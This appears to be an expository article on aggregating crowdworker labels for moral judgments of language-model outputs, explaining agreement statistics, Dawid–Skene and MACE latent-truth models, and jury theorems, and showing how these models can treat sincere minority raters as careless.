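# Combining crowd labels and screening raters when moral questions may have no single correct answer

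## What crowdworkers are asked to judge, and how their answers are combined

Annotation means labeling data so that researchers can use it to train or test a machine-learning model. For example, an annotator might mark a film review as positive or negative, or a chatbot's answer as helpful or unhelpful. Much of this work goes to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Any one person can misread a text, get tired or click at random, so researchers usually collect several labels for each text. They then combine these into one, because most training and testing procedures use a single label per text.

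This makes good sense when the question has a correct answer, but researchers now do the same with moral questions. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), a dataset about moral judgment in models that handle both images and text, Mechanical Turk workers saw a picture of a social setting with three to five descriptions of what someone might do there. They rated each action from 1 (very unacceptable) to 5 (very acceptable). Workers needed more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and they had to pass a qualification task on using the scale and distinguishing what the picture contributed from what the text did. This screening doesn't test whether a worker's moral ratings are right, and it isn't obvious how one could test that.

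### Basic terms

A *rater* is a person, or a model standing in for a person, who labels things. Other writers say annotator, worker, labeler or coder. An *item* is what the rater judges, such as an anecdote, a comment or a model's answer. A *label* is the category or score a rater gives an item.

*Majority vote* gives each item the label that most of its raters chose, but researchers still have to decide how to handle neutral answers and items without a clear majority. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten raters per scenario picked the preferable of two actions or answered "neutral", which counted as half a vote for each action. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) used three raters per item and excluded items without a usable majority from the relevant scores. It was also more careful than most papers in describing the majority label, which it called a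 "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

A *reliability weight* is a number that sets how much each rater's vote counts, based on an estimate of how trustworthy that rater is. This estimate can come from *gold questions*, which are items with answers fixed in advance, mixed into the work to score raters.

Researchers also want to know how far their raters agree at all. The share of items on which two raters gave the same label is a poor guide, because raters who never read a word would still often coincide. If both say "fine" nine times out of ten at random, they will agree on 82% of items. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this in the case of two raters:

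κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each rater used each label at the same rate but ignored the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean agreement below chance. Fleiss's kappa applies a similar correction to larger panels. *Krippendorff's alpha* is based on disagreement and is calculated as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with missing labels and with ordered scales, where a 1 and a 5 should count as further apart than a 4 and a 5.

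Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, warn against reading too much into either statistic. High agreement shows that the labelling process is repeatable, but not that the labels are right. Low agreement can result from careless work or from a question on which careful people disagree.

### Three questions that all pass for ethics

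Papers on ethics and language models put at least three different questions to raters, and "correct" means something different for each.

Some studies ask raters to identify the moral language in a text. For the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Raters marked each tweet for ten kinds of moral sentiment, or as non-moral. The ten kinds come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into five pairs of virtue and vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. The raters were undergraduate research assistants who went through repeated training sessions, so this was not strictly crowdwork. Hoover and colleagues report thirteen raters, as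 does *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), but Ren, Mitchell and Roughan report 23 in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a reanalysis of the corpus. Each tweet has between three and eight sets of labels, and most have three or four.

A rater can do this job without sharing the moral outlook in the text. Someone who dislikes appeals to authority can still recognise one. Raters can therefore be right or wrong about what a tweet expresses, yet they agreed poorly. Across all ten sentiments, Fleiss's kappa ran from 0.16 on the All Lives Matter tweets to 0.38 on the Black Lives Matter tweets. Kappa is low partly because some labels are rare. Only six of the 4,961 tweets in the hate-speech subset were labelled "purity". Kappa for purity there is 0.10, but an adjusted version that allows for the rarity is 0.98, because the raters nearly always agreed that purity was absent.

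Rarity doesn't explain all the disagreement, though. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a similar dataset about the values behind arguments. Raters were shown an argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas to the forefront. One thought it rested on universalism, presumably because more parties give more people a chance. Another thought it rested on achievement and personal security, and neither reading looks like a mistake.

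The "majority" labels in the Twitter corpus also include ties. Hoover and colleagues counted a sentiment as present if at least half of the raters marked it, so two out of four were enough. Of the resulting labels for tweets about the 2016 US election, 2,979 were decided by an even number of raters, and 61% of those were ties.

In a second kind of task, raters apply a written rule. For example, a social media company may want to know which posts break its content policy. The correct label is whatever the policy implies, so a rater who thinks the policy is foolish can still label correctly, but will get some posts wrong if they follow their conscience instead.

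Raters may also be asked for their own verdict on whether an action or answer is morally acceptable, as the *MM-SCALE* workers were. For such verdicts, the meaning of "correct" is disputed. It might mean that the label honestly reports what the rater thinks, matches what most people think, or matches the moral truth, if there is one.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three raters read the same 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would be best for the person described (Fleiss's kappa of 0.92), but much less on which action was preferable (0.32 in one version of the question and 0.36 in the other). Inattention is unlikely to explain the gap, since the raters had read the dilemmas closely enough to agree about the person's interests.

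### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset builders should decide beforehand which kind of answer they want. *Descriptive* annotation asks raters for their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a very fine-grained opinion survey. *Prescriptive* annotation asks raters to put their own beliefs aside and apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Rule-following tasks are prescriptive, tasks that ask for personal verdicts are normally descriptive, and tasks that ask raters to detect moral language can be either. The Twitter corpus doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its raters had a coding guide and training but were also told not to pursue agreement at the expense of their own judgment.

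To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Group | What the raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
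| Control | The same question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

In the control group, asking about "criteria" and supplying a definition did not improve agreement, and the posts that divided raters did not differ systematically from those that divided the descriptive group. Raters apparently fill gaps in the rule with their own opinions. This is one experiment on one topic, but if the result generalises, researchers who give raters a one-line definition of "harmful" and treat their disagreements as mistakes are unknowingly surveying their opinions.

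The distinction matters for combining labels because it determines what a disagreement can mean. Under a prescriptive scheme, a split vote means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, so taking the majority label is a reasonable fix. Under a descriptive scheme, a split may come from a real difference in belief or from carelessness, and agreement statistics cannot tell these apart. Reducing the votes to one label also discards the range of beliefs that the labels were collected to record. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range takes dozens if not hundreds of raters per item, and most datasets have far fewer.

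### A running example

Suppose ten raters judge 40 answers from a language model as acceptable or unacceptable. All ten are attentive, meaning they read every answer and report what they think. They all agree on 20 *clear items*. On the other 20, the *disputed items*, the same three raters always say acceptable and the other seven say unacceptable. These three are *dissenters*, attentive raters who hold a minority view on some items. A *careless rater* gives labels that do not depend on the item's content.

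| Items | Seven raters | Three dissenters | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clear | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| 10 clear | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| 20 disputed | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

Majority vote labels 30 answers unacceptable and 10 acceptable. These labels don't distinguish unacceptable answers that all ten raters condemned from those that three raters would defend.

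In the running example, Krippendorff's alpha for the whole panel is about 0.52. It would also be about 0.52 for ten other raters who share a single moral view, judge a set of answers of which half are acceptable by that view, and mislabel about one in seven at random. Pairwise agreement distinguishes the two panels, but a paper that reports only one number for the panel omits it. Cohen's kappa in the running example is 1 between any two raters on the same side and only 0.2 between raters on opposite sides, whereas random errors would give all pairs similar kappas.

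Each dissenter matches the majority label on only 20 of 40 answers, as a careless rater tossing a coin would on average. If a researcher used each rater's match rate as a reliability weight, the vote on each disputed item would go from 7–3 to 7–1.5, halving the dissenters' influence because they disagreed with the majority. Real disagreement is seldom this neat, but the simplified example makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

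### What researchers report doing

For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at the main computational-linguistics venues. They found no stated procedure for resolving disagreement in 75.6% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025, a figure that includes tasks with one rater per item and tasks where the researchers averaged the scores. Another 12.0% used majority vote. About 9% used adjudication, in which people settle the disputed cases through discussion until the raters agree (5.5%), a ruling by an expert (2.2%) or a ruling by an additional rater (1.4%). Eleven tasks (0.6%) used soft labels, which keep the shares of raters behind each label instead of choosing one label, and two used weighted voting.

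About half of the tasks with a stated method used majority vote. Klie and colleagues found much the same in an earlier survey of papers introducing text datasets. Majority voting was the usual method, and only three datasets reported a probabilistic one. Much has been written about statistical methods for combining labels, but few people seem to use them.

Discarding labels or raters after collection is more common, at 23.9% of tasks in 2022–2025. Among papers that used crowdworkers, the share with such checks was higher for subjective and social topics, such as hate speech, bias and stance, than for the rest (72% against 62.5%). Those are the topics where one would expect the most dissenters. All these figures are rough. The model's agreement with the reading the researchers settled on was only moderate (an alpha of 0.54 for how papers resolve disagreement and 0.60 for filtering). Two human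 readers agreed even less about filtering (0.19), largely because papers describe it vaguely. Researchers may also have used procedures that their papers don't report.

### Where the positions part

Researchers largely agree on how to handle the 20 clear answers but disagree about the other 20. Some treat the labels as noisy readings of a single consensus answer. They use latent-truth models such as Dawid–Skene and MACE to infer each item's correct label together with each rater's reliability. Opponents of this approach would keep the 7–3 split as the finding and train or test models on it. An intermediate position allows each group of raters its own correct answer, so the three dissenters can be reliable by their own group's standard. Researchers in peer prediction do not try to determine the answer. They study how to pay raters so that honest reporting is their best strategy, scoring each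 report against other raters' reports. Finally, one can treat "unacceptable" as the outcome of a vote, which requires justifying who got to vote and under what rule.

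## How Dawid–Skene and MACE infer a hidden correct label

Weighting raters by how often they match the majority is circular, because the majority label comes from the same raters whose reliability is in doubt. If two careless raters outvote a careful one, this method lowers the careful rater's weight. We could work out each rater's reliability from the correct labels, or the correct labels from each rater's reliability, but we start out knowing neither.

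Latent-truth models treat each item's correct label as an unobserved quantity and estimate it together with the raters' reliabilities. A fitting procedure searches for the correct labels and reliabilities that would make the observed labels most probable. The researcher needs no answer key, which is useful for moral questions because they seldom have one. But using these models still means assuming that each question has a correct answer.

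### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known model of this kind comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often individual clinicians make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's "true" response. Their data came from five anaesthetists who read standard forms on 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings.

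Besides the correct labels, the model has two sets of unknown numbers. The *class prevalence* π_k is the share of items whose true category is k. Each rater j also has a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row per true category and one column per label. Its entry c_j(l | k) is the probability that rater j gives label l to an item whose true category is k. A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A careless rater's matrix has identical rows, because the label doesn't depend on the item.

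In the model, each item has a true category, drawn at random with the prevalences as probabilities. Each rater then independently draws a label from the matching row of their own matrix. Since the true category is unknown, the probability of the labels on item i is a sum over all the categories it might belong to:

P(labels on item i) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j c_j(y_ij | k)

Here y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i, and Π_j means multiplying over all the raters. Multiplying these probabilities over all the items gives the *likelihood*, which measures how well a set of prevalences and matrices accounts for the data. Dawid and Skene maximised it with an algorithm called expectation–maximisation, or EM, which works as follows:

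1. Start with a guess at the correct labels. The majority vote will do.
2. M-step: pretend the guess is right. Set each prevalence to the share of items in that category, and fill in each rater's matrix by counting how often they gave each label to items in each category.
3. E-step: use those numbers to recalculate how probable each category is for each item, with the formula below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

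P(true category of i is k | labels) = π_k Π_j c_j(y_ij | k) / Σ_m π_m Π_j c_j(y_ij | m)

This is Bayes' theorem, and its result is the *posterior* probability. After the first round the guesses are probabilities, so an item that is 80% likely to belong to category 1 counts as 0.8 of an item in that category in the next M-step. No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". It can still settle on a solution that isn't the best, which matters for the running example below.

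Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic refitted the model to the anaesthetists' data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2023). They estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, and the rest in the other two. The anaesthetist who rated the forms three times gave category-1 patients the correct rating about 86% of the time and a rating one step too high about 10% of the time. The fitted model assigned 40 of the 45 patients to a single category with near certainty. One of the uncertain patients had a 60% probability of being in category 2 and a 40% probability of being in category 1.

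A confusion matrix can also describe a rater who needs more or less evidence than others before giving a label. Pullin and colleagues give the example of five dentists who looked for decay in dental X-rays. On 789 teeth, the fifth dentist saw decay and the other four saw none. In the fitted model, the first four are very good at recognising healthy teeth and worse at spotting decay, while the fifth is the other way round. There is some hope of checking this for teeth, since a dentist can examine the tooth directly by eye and touch, but it's much less clear what the equivalent would be for a moral label.

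Skene also worked on a study that is relevant to the moral case. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), ten anaesthetists judged whether 200 patients were fit for an elective operation. Wilson and colleagues used kappa to find clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well. They also estimated a "true" category for each patient (the quotation marks are theirs) and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism relative to the consensus. The first analysis describes schools of judgment. A latent-truth model gives only the second kind of description, in which individuals deviate from a single standard.

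### One accuracy per rater

A simpler version of Dawid–Skene replaces each rater's confusion matrix with a single probability p that the rater reports the correct label, whatever that label is. It is called the *one-coin model* because it treats whether a rater gets each item right as the flip of one biased coin.

With two labels, the E-step then becomes a weighted vote. Suppose a rater with accuracy p says that an answer is acceptable. They do this with probability p if it really is acceptable and with probability 1 − p if it isn't, so their vote multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by p/(1 − p). An "unacceptable" vote divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

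ln(odds of "acceptable") = ln(π_A/π_U) + (sum of w_j over raters who said "acceptable") − (sum of w_j over raters who said "unacceptable")

w_j = ln(p_j / (1 − p_j))

A rater with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of about 2.2, and one with accuracy 0.7 gets about 0.85, so one rater at 0.9 outweighs two at 0.7, but not three. The weight is zero at an accuracy of 0.5 and negative below that, where a rater's vote counts against the label they chose.

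The one-coin model describes real crowdworkers poorly, even on factual tasks. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested it in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2023), using seven datasets with two labels and known answers, such as whether a photograph shows a certain kind of bird. They measured the gap between each worker's accuracy on the two categories, then shuffled the correct answers 999 times to see what gaps chance would produce. The real gaps were too large to be chance in all seven datasets. The median gap ranged from 6.5 percentage points for the sentiment of film reviews to 41 points for the bird photographs. This is a reason to prefer the full confusion matrix, which lets a worker's accuracy differ between categories.

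### MACE

In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) present MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which is designed to detect crowdworkers who click quickly to earn more and pay no attention to the item. Some of these workers pick labels at random, and others always choose the first option. If several who always choose the first option work on the same item, they can win the majority vote.

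In MACE, each item has a true label, and all labels are equally likely beforehand. Each time a rater labels an item, a hidden switch determines what happens. With probability θ_j, the rater's *competence*, rater j reports the true label. Otherwise the rater guesses, and the label comes from a fixed *guessing habit* ξ_j, a set of probabilities that is the same for every item. So the probability of a label is:

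P(rater j says l | true label is k) = θ_j × [1 if l = k, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(l)

MACE assumes that a rater who isn't guessing always gives the correct label, though a guesser can also be right by luck. Hovy and colleagues admit that this isn't realistic, but they wanted few parameters because a model with many can fit coincidences in the data. With four labels, Dawid–Skene has 12 free parameters per rater and MACE has four.

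This simplification is awkward for moral labels. MACE assumes that a rater either reports the correct label or produces one that has nothing to do with the item. If a rater reads the item carefully and reaches a different conclusion, MACE therefore counts that label as a guess.

With only two labels, MACE and Dawid–Skene are closer than they look. Both use two numbers per rater, and one can convert between them:

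competence = c(acceptable | acceptable) + c(unacceptable | unacceptable) − 1

The remaining differences are that MACE doesn't allow a rater to be worse than chance and doesn't estimate the prevalences.

Hovy and colleagues trained MACE with EM from 100 random starting points, running 50 rounds from each and keeping the solution with the highest likelihood. They also tried variational Bayes, which adds prior beliefs about the raters. Its prior on competence favours values near 0 and 1 because they assumed that nearly every worker either tries to get the answer right or doesn't care.

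Researchers can give MACE control items, whose correct answers they already know. Training holds those answers fixed and uses them to estimate the raters' competence, which affects the inferred labels on the other items. Hovy and colleagues say the more usual practice is to remove raters who get the control items wrong.

### How well the models did on tasks with known answers

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels that also had expert answers. The workers judged whether one sentence implies another, which of two events came first, and which sense of a word a sentence used. Ten workers labelled each item.

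| Percentage of labels recovered correctly | Sentence implication (800 items) | Order of events (462) | Word sense (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90 | 93 | 99 |
| MACE, all items | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| MACE with priors, the 90% of items with the least uncertainty | 96 | 97 | 100 |

MACE improved only slightly on majority vote when both had to label every item. It was more clearly useful for identifying reliable workers. With priors, its competence scores correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 in all three datasets, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a worker's average agreement with the others. Hovy and colleagues suggested using the scores to invite good workers back and block bad ones.

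They also simulated panels of 20 raters, of whom zero to ten were good raters who answered correctly 95% of the time. The rest chose at random or always gave the same label. MACE needed fewer good raters than majority vote did to recover the correct labels. But the simulated bad raters behaved exactly as the guessers in MACE's model do, so one would expect MACE to handle them well. None of the simulated raters held a consistent minority view.

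*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on the same three datasets and on a larger one from *Phrase Detectives*, an online game. Players classify phrases in a text, for example as introducing something new or referring back to something already mentioned. The game data covered 5,892 items and 294 players, many of them unreliable.

On the word-sense and event-order data, the choice of model hardly mattered. On sentence implication, Dawid–Skene got 92% right and MACE 93%, against 90% for majority vote. The differences were larger on the game data, where Dawid–Skene got 94%, MACE 93% and majority vote 88%. A model that assumed all players were equally good got 87%. So the models help most when raters differ a lot in quality, and little when most raters are good. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite a similar 2019 finding by Li and colleagues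 that many advanced methods did no better than majority vote on datasets with plenty of labels per item.

The game data also included seven players who had confessed to spamming, or labelling without regard to the text. They almost always chose "new", the most common category, and their median accuracy was 55%. Some spammers scored much higher, and some of the good players scored lower than the best spammers. Paun and colleagues concluded that poor accuracy alone isn't a good sign of spamming.

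The fitted models did detect the difference. For one confessed spammer, Dawid–Skene estimated a matrix with nearly identical rows, and MACE estimated a competence of zero. For one of the good players, MACE estimated a competence of 0.92. When a spammer's rows are identical, their vote has no effect on the label Dawid–Skene infers, because it multiplies the probability of every category by the same factor, which cancels out.

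The hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, which pulls each rater's matrix towards a population average, scored 89% on the game data, worse than the original. Paun and colleagues think this is because the players formed two groups, a few very good ones and many poor ones, so no single average described them. A panel split by moral outlook would also have two groups, but they would differ in outlook rather than skill.

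### The running example under each model

In the running example, the three dissenters call the 20 disputed answers acceptable and the other seven raters call them unacceptable. EM starts from the majority vote, which labels 30 answers unacceptable and 10 acceptable. In the M-step, the seven raters match these labels perfectly, which makes the labels certain in the E-step. Nothing changes in later rounds, so the majority labels become the inferred truth.

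The table shows how each model would then describe the ten raters. For comparison, it also gives average results for three other kinds of rater who might have labelled the same 40 answers.

| Rater | One-coin accuracy and weight | "Acceptable" when that is the inferred truth | "Unacceptable" when that is the inferred truth | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 1 (no upper limit) | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 1 |
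| Each dissenter | 0.5 (0) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 30 | 1/3 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 (0) | 5 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 0 |
| Always clicks "acceptable" | 0.25 (−1.1) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| Reads a third of the answers, clicks "acceptable" on the rest | 0.5 (0) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 30 | 1/3 |

The one-coin model reduces the dissenters' influence the most. Their accuracy is 0.5, so their labels get zero weight, even on the clear answers, where they agreed with everyone else. Weighting by match rate only halved their influence.

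The full confusion matrix is more informative, and in it the dissenters look lenient. They agree with the model on every answer it labels acceptable, but on only 10 of the 30 it labels unacceptable. Their "unacceptable" votes therefore carry a lot of weight, since a lenient rater who objects probably has a good reason. Their "acceptable" votes carry little, because each one multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by only 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. They vote "acceptable" on every disputed answer, so their votes count least where they disagree with the other raters.

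MACE, fitted by maximum likelihood without priors, estimates that each dissenter has a competence of 1/3 and always clicks "acceptable" when guessing. This matches the table, since a rater with these parameters says "acceptable" on every acceptable answer, whether reporting or guessing, and "unacceptable" on a third of the unacceptable ones. It implies that the dissenters guessed two thirds of the time, although by assumption they read every answer. The priors that Hovy and colleagues used would lower the competence further, to below 0.2, because they pull the guessing habit towards an even split, so that guessing can also explain some of the "unacceptable" votes.

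The last row of the table is the most troubling because all three models give the same estimates for a dissenter as for someone who reads a third of the answers and clicks "acceptable" on the rest. Comparing raters could distinguish the two, since the three dissenters click "acceptable" on the same 20 answers, while three lazy raters would do so on different ones. The models' estimates for each rater don't use this overlap, because the models treat each rater's errors as independent of everyone else's.

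This solution takes the majority labels as the truth, but EM would also have stayed at the dissenters' labels if it had started there. The three dissenters would then be perfect raters, and the other seven would be overly strict, saying "acceptable" on only 10 of 30 acceptable answers. This second solution is as coherent as the first. Its likelihood is lower only because seven raters, instead of three, depart from the labels taken as true. If the panel had contained seven lenient raters and three strict ones, the best solution would have taken the lenient raters' labels as the truth.

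Which raters are on the panel can also matter for individual items. Crowdworkers usually label only part of a dataset, so suppose that only the three dissenters label a new answer, and all three call it acceptable. Their votes don't change the one-coin model's estimate, which stays at a 75% probability that the answer is unacceptable because 30 of the first 40 were. The full Dawid–Skene model raises the probability that it is acceptable from 25% to 53%, which is still low given that all three agreed.

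### A posterior is not a share of opinion

Latent-truth models give each label a posterior probability, which is how sure one should be that the label is correct if the model is right. A posterior of 84% doesn't mean that about 84% of people would choose that label, because more votes make one surer of the correct label even when opinion is just as divided as before.

If all raters have an accuracy of 0.7 and both labels are equally likely beforehand, each vote for a label multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each vote against it divides them by the same number. With a 6–4 split, four votes on each side cancel out, leaving two for the majority label. Its odds are then 2.33² ≈ 5.4, a probability of about 84%.

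| Votes | Share of raters in the majority | Posterior probability of the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 60% | 84% |
| 12–8 | 60% | 97% |
| 30–20 | 60% | 99.98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | more than 99.9999% |

The posterior here depends only on the difference between the two vote counts. A 51–49 split, where opinion is almost evenly divided, therefore gives the same posterior as a 6–4 split.

Treating a 60–40 vote as strong evidence for the majority label makes sense if 100 raters are independently trying to read a blurry number plate. It makes much less sense if 60 people think an answer is acceptable and 40 think it isn't, since adding more raters doesn't make the minority less sincere. The 60–40 split also fits the model rather badly. If every rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of 60 or smaller should occur only about 2% of the time. But the calculation compares only two possibilities,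 that "acceptable" is correct or that "unacceptable" is, and doesn't include the possibility that people simply disagree. "Unacceptable" fits the votes far worse, so "acceptable" gets nearly all the probability.

The same thing happens to the disputed answers in the running example. Perfect raters would make the odds infinite, so we add one imaginary label to each cell of every confusion matrix, a standard way to avoid zeros. A 7–3 split then gives odds of about 30 million to one that the answer is unacceptable.

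Researchers use "soft labels" for both the shares of raters behind each label and the posteriors of a latent-truth model, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses the term for both. Someone who wants to train a model on the division of opinion needs the shares, because a model trained on Dawid–Skene posteriors would learn to treat nearly every disputed answer as certain.

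A related problem arises with MACE's option to leave out uncertain items, which ranks the items by uncertainty and drops as many as the researcher asks for. In the running example, if the fitted probabilities fall just short of certainty, the disputed answers rank as the least certain, even though the remaining doubt is negligible. A researcher who kept the most certain half of the data would be left with the 20 clear answers and might not notice that all the disputed ones had gone.

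### What the models assume

The basic assumption is that each item has one correct label, which is among the available options. Pullin and colleagues qualify this by saying that the aim is to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Burrell and Schoenebeck likewise say that assuming an objective truth is sensible for the simple tasks they studied but not for all crowdsourcing.

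Whether the running example breaks this assumption depends on what the labels are supposed to mean. If there is a moral fact about each answer, the assumption holds and either the seven or the three are wrong about the disputed ones, though the votes don't show which. If the raters were reporting their own views, as in descriptive annotation, there was no single label that all ten were trying to report, so the assumption fails for the disputed answers.

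The models also assume that raters make their errors independently, once the correct label is given. The running example clearly breaks this one. According to the fitted matrices, each dissenter has a 2/3 chance of saying "acceptable" when the inferred truth is "unacceptable". If the three did so independently, we would expect the following pattern on those 30 answers:

| What the three dissenters say | Expected number of answers | Actual number |
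|---|---|---|
| All three "acceptable" | 8.9 | 20 |
| A mixture | 20 | 0 |
| All three "unacceptable" | 1.1 | 10 |

Comparing pairs of raters would reveal the problem, but more obvious checks can miss it. One way to check a model is to simulate new labels from it and see whether they resemble the real ones. Pullin and colleagues illustrate this with the overall share of one label, but warn that a proper assessment needs more comparisons. In the running example, 60% of all labels are "unacceptable" and the fitted Dawid–Skene model predicts exactly 60%, so it passes this test even though it is wrong about how the raters' labels are related.

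Dawid–Skene also assumes that all items with the same correct label are equally difficult for a given rater. The example violates this assumption too, because the dissenters label all ten clearly unacceptable answers "unacceptable" but none of the disputed ones. The assumption often fails on factual tasks as well. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested it for each of the two categories in their seven datasets and found significant variation in difficulty in 10 of the 14 cases, although they doubt that all of these differences matter in practice.

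Some newer models therefore add a difficulty for each item. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, argue that Dawid–Skene fails to reproduce important features of real rating data, and they extend it with terms for how difficult an item is, how well it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess. Lefort and colleagues go further by removing the most ambiguous items before training, but they work mainly with images, where an ambiguous item may be a photograph too poor for anyone to identify. These changes account for differences in difficulty between items, but moral disagreement isn't obviously a matter of difficulty. Dissenters may find the disputed answers easy to judge and still judge them differently. Models with a separate correct answer for each group of raters address this kind of disagreement more directly.

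Finally, the raters must mostly be better than chance, because the hidden categories can't be identified from the confusion matrices alone. Swapping the names of the two categories and rearranging everyone's matrix to match leaves the likelihood unchanged, but turns all the good raters into systematically wrong ones. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids this, and so does a prior that favours accurate raters. Pullin and colleagues, for example, centre their default prior on an accuracy of 0.6. Paun and colleagues instead used a few items with known answers, such as five per category, to work out which category was which.

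The running example meets this assumption, but that depends on its mix of items. Measured against the majority labels, the panel's average accuracy is 0.85, well above chance, and the dissenters' accuracy is 0.5, exactly chance. If 30 of the 40 answers were disputed and only 10 were clear, the dissenters would match the majority on just 10, and the one-coin model would give them a negative weight. It would then treat a dissenter's label of "acceptable" as evidence that the answer was unacceptable.

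## The case for estimating one consensus answer

In the running example, all ten raters read every answer, but a researcher with real labels doesn't know whether this is true. The three who keep clicking "acceptable" may not have read the answers, and a plain vote count gives them the same weight as everyone else. Attentive people also make moral mistakes that they would admit if someone pointed them out. They may miss that the person in the story is a child, or forget to ask who bears the burden of a generous gesture. A method that finds the more careful raters and gives them more weight should remove some of these mistakes.

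But calling something a mistake requires a standard. Defenders of latent-truth models can say that at least some moral questions have correct answers, which the raters are trying to find. Or they can say that the hidden label is just the consensus of a particular group, which may be worth knowing even if the group is wrong.

### If moral questions have correct answers

Moral questions can plausibly have correct answers. For example, few people think it's a matter of taste whether a chatbot should help someone poison a neighbour. If raters are slightly better than chance at such questions and their mistakes are unrelated, the mistakes should mostly cancel out in a large panel.

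The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet made this precise in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem. An odd number n of people choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with n and approaches 1:

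P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. In a large group, the share of people who are right is usually close to 60%, so the majority is usually right.

This is probably the best argument for latent-truth models in ethics, since it doesn't require moral experts. But it assumes that moral judgments can be correct or incorrect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. Someone who thinks moral judgments only express attitudes will therefore reject the argument.

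The independence condition is a problem even for those who accept moral truth. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they learned their morals from the same sources. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's condition requires the state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a trial, that state is whether the defendant is guilty, but the jurors also share a later common cause, the evidence, which may mislead them all. In the moral case, the moral fact would have to be the latest common cause of all the raters' answers. Raters who grew up with the same religion, schoolbooks and television have more recent influences in common.

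Suppose that, because of a shared upbringing, each rater is right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Number of raters | Majority is right, independent raters | Majority is right, shared upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

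Adding raters removes individual mistakes, but not errors that all the raters learned. A large panel is still more accurate than a small one. This is consistent with a more general theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove for large, fallible crowds.

Considering the two kinds of question separately restores independence, because the raters' errors are unrelated within each kind. But on the questions where upbringing misleads them, the raters are worse than chance, so adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The encyclopedia calls this a "fundamental tension between independence and competence".

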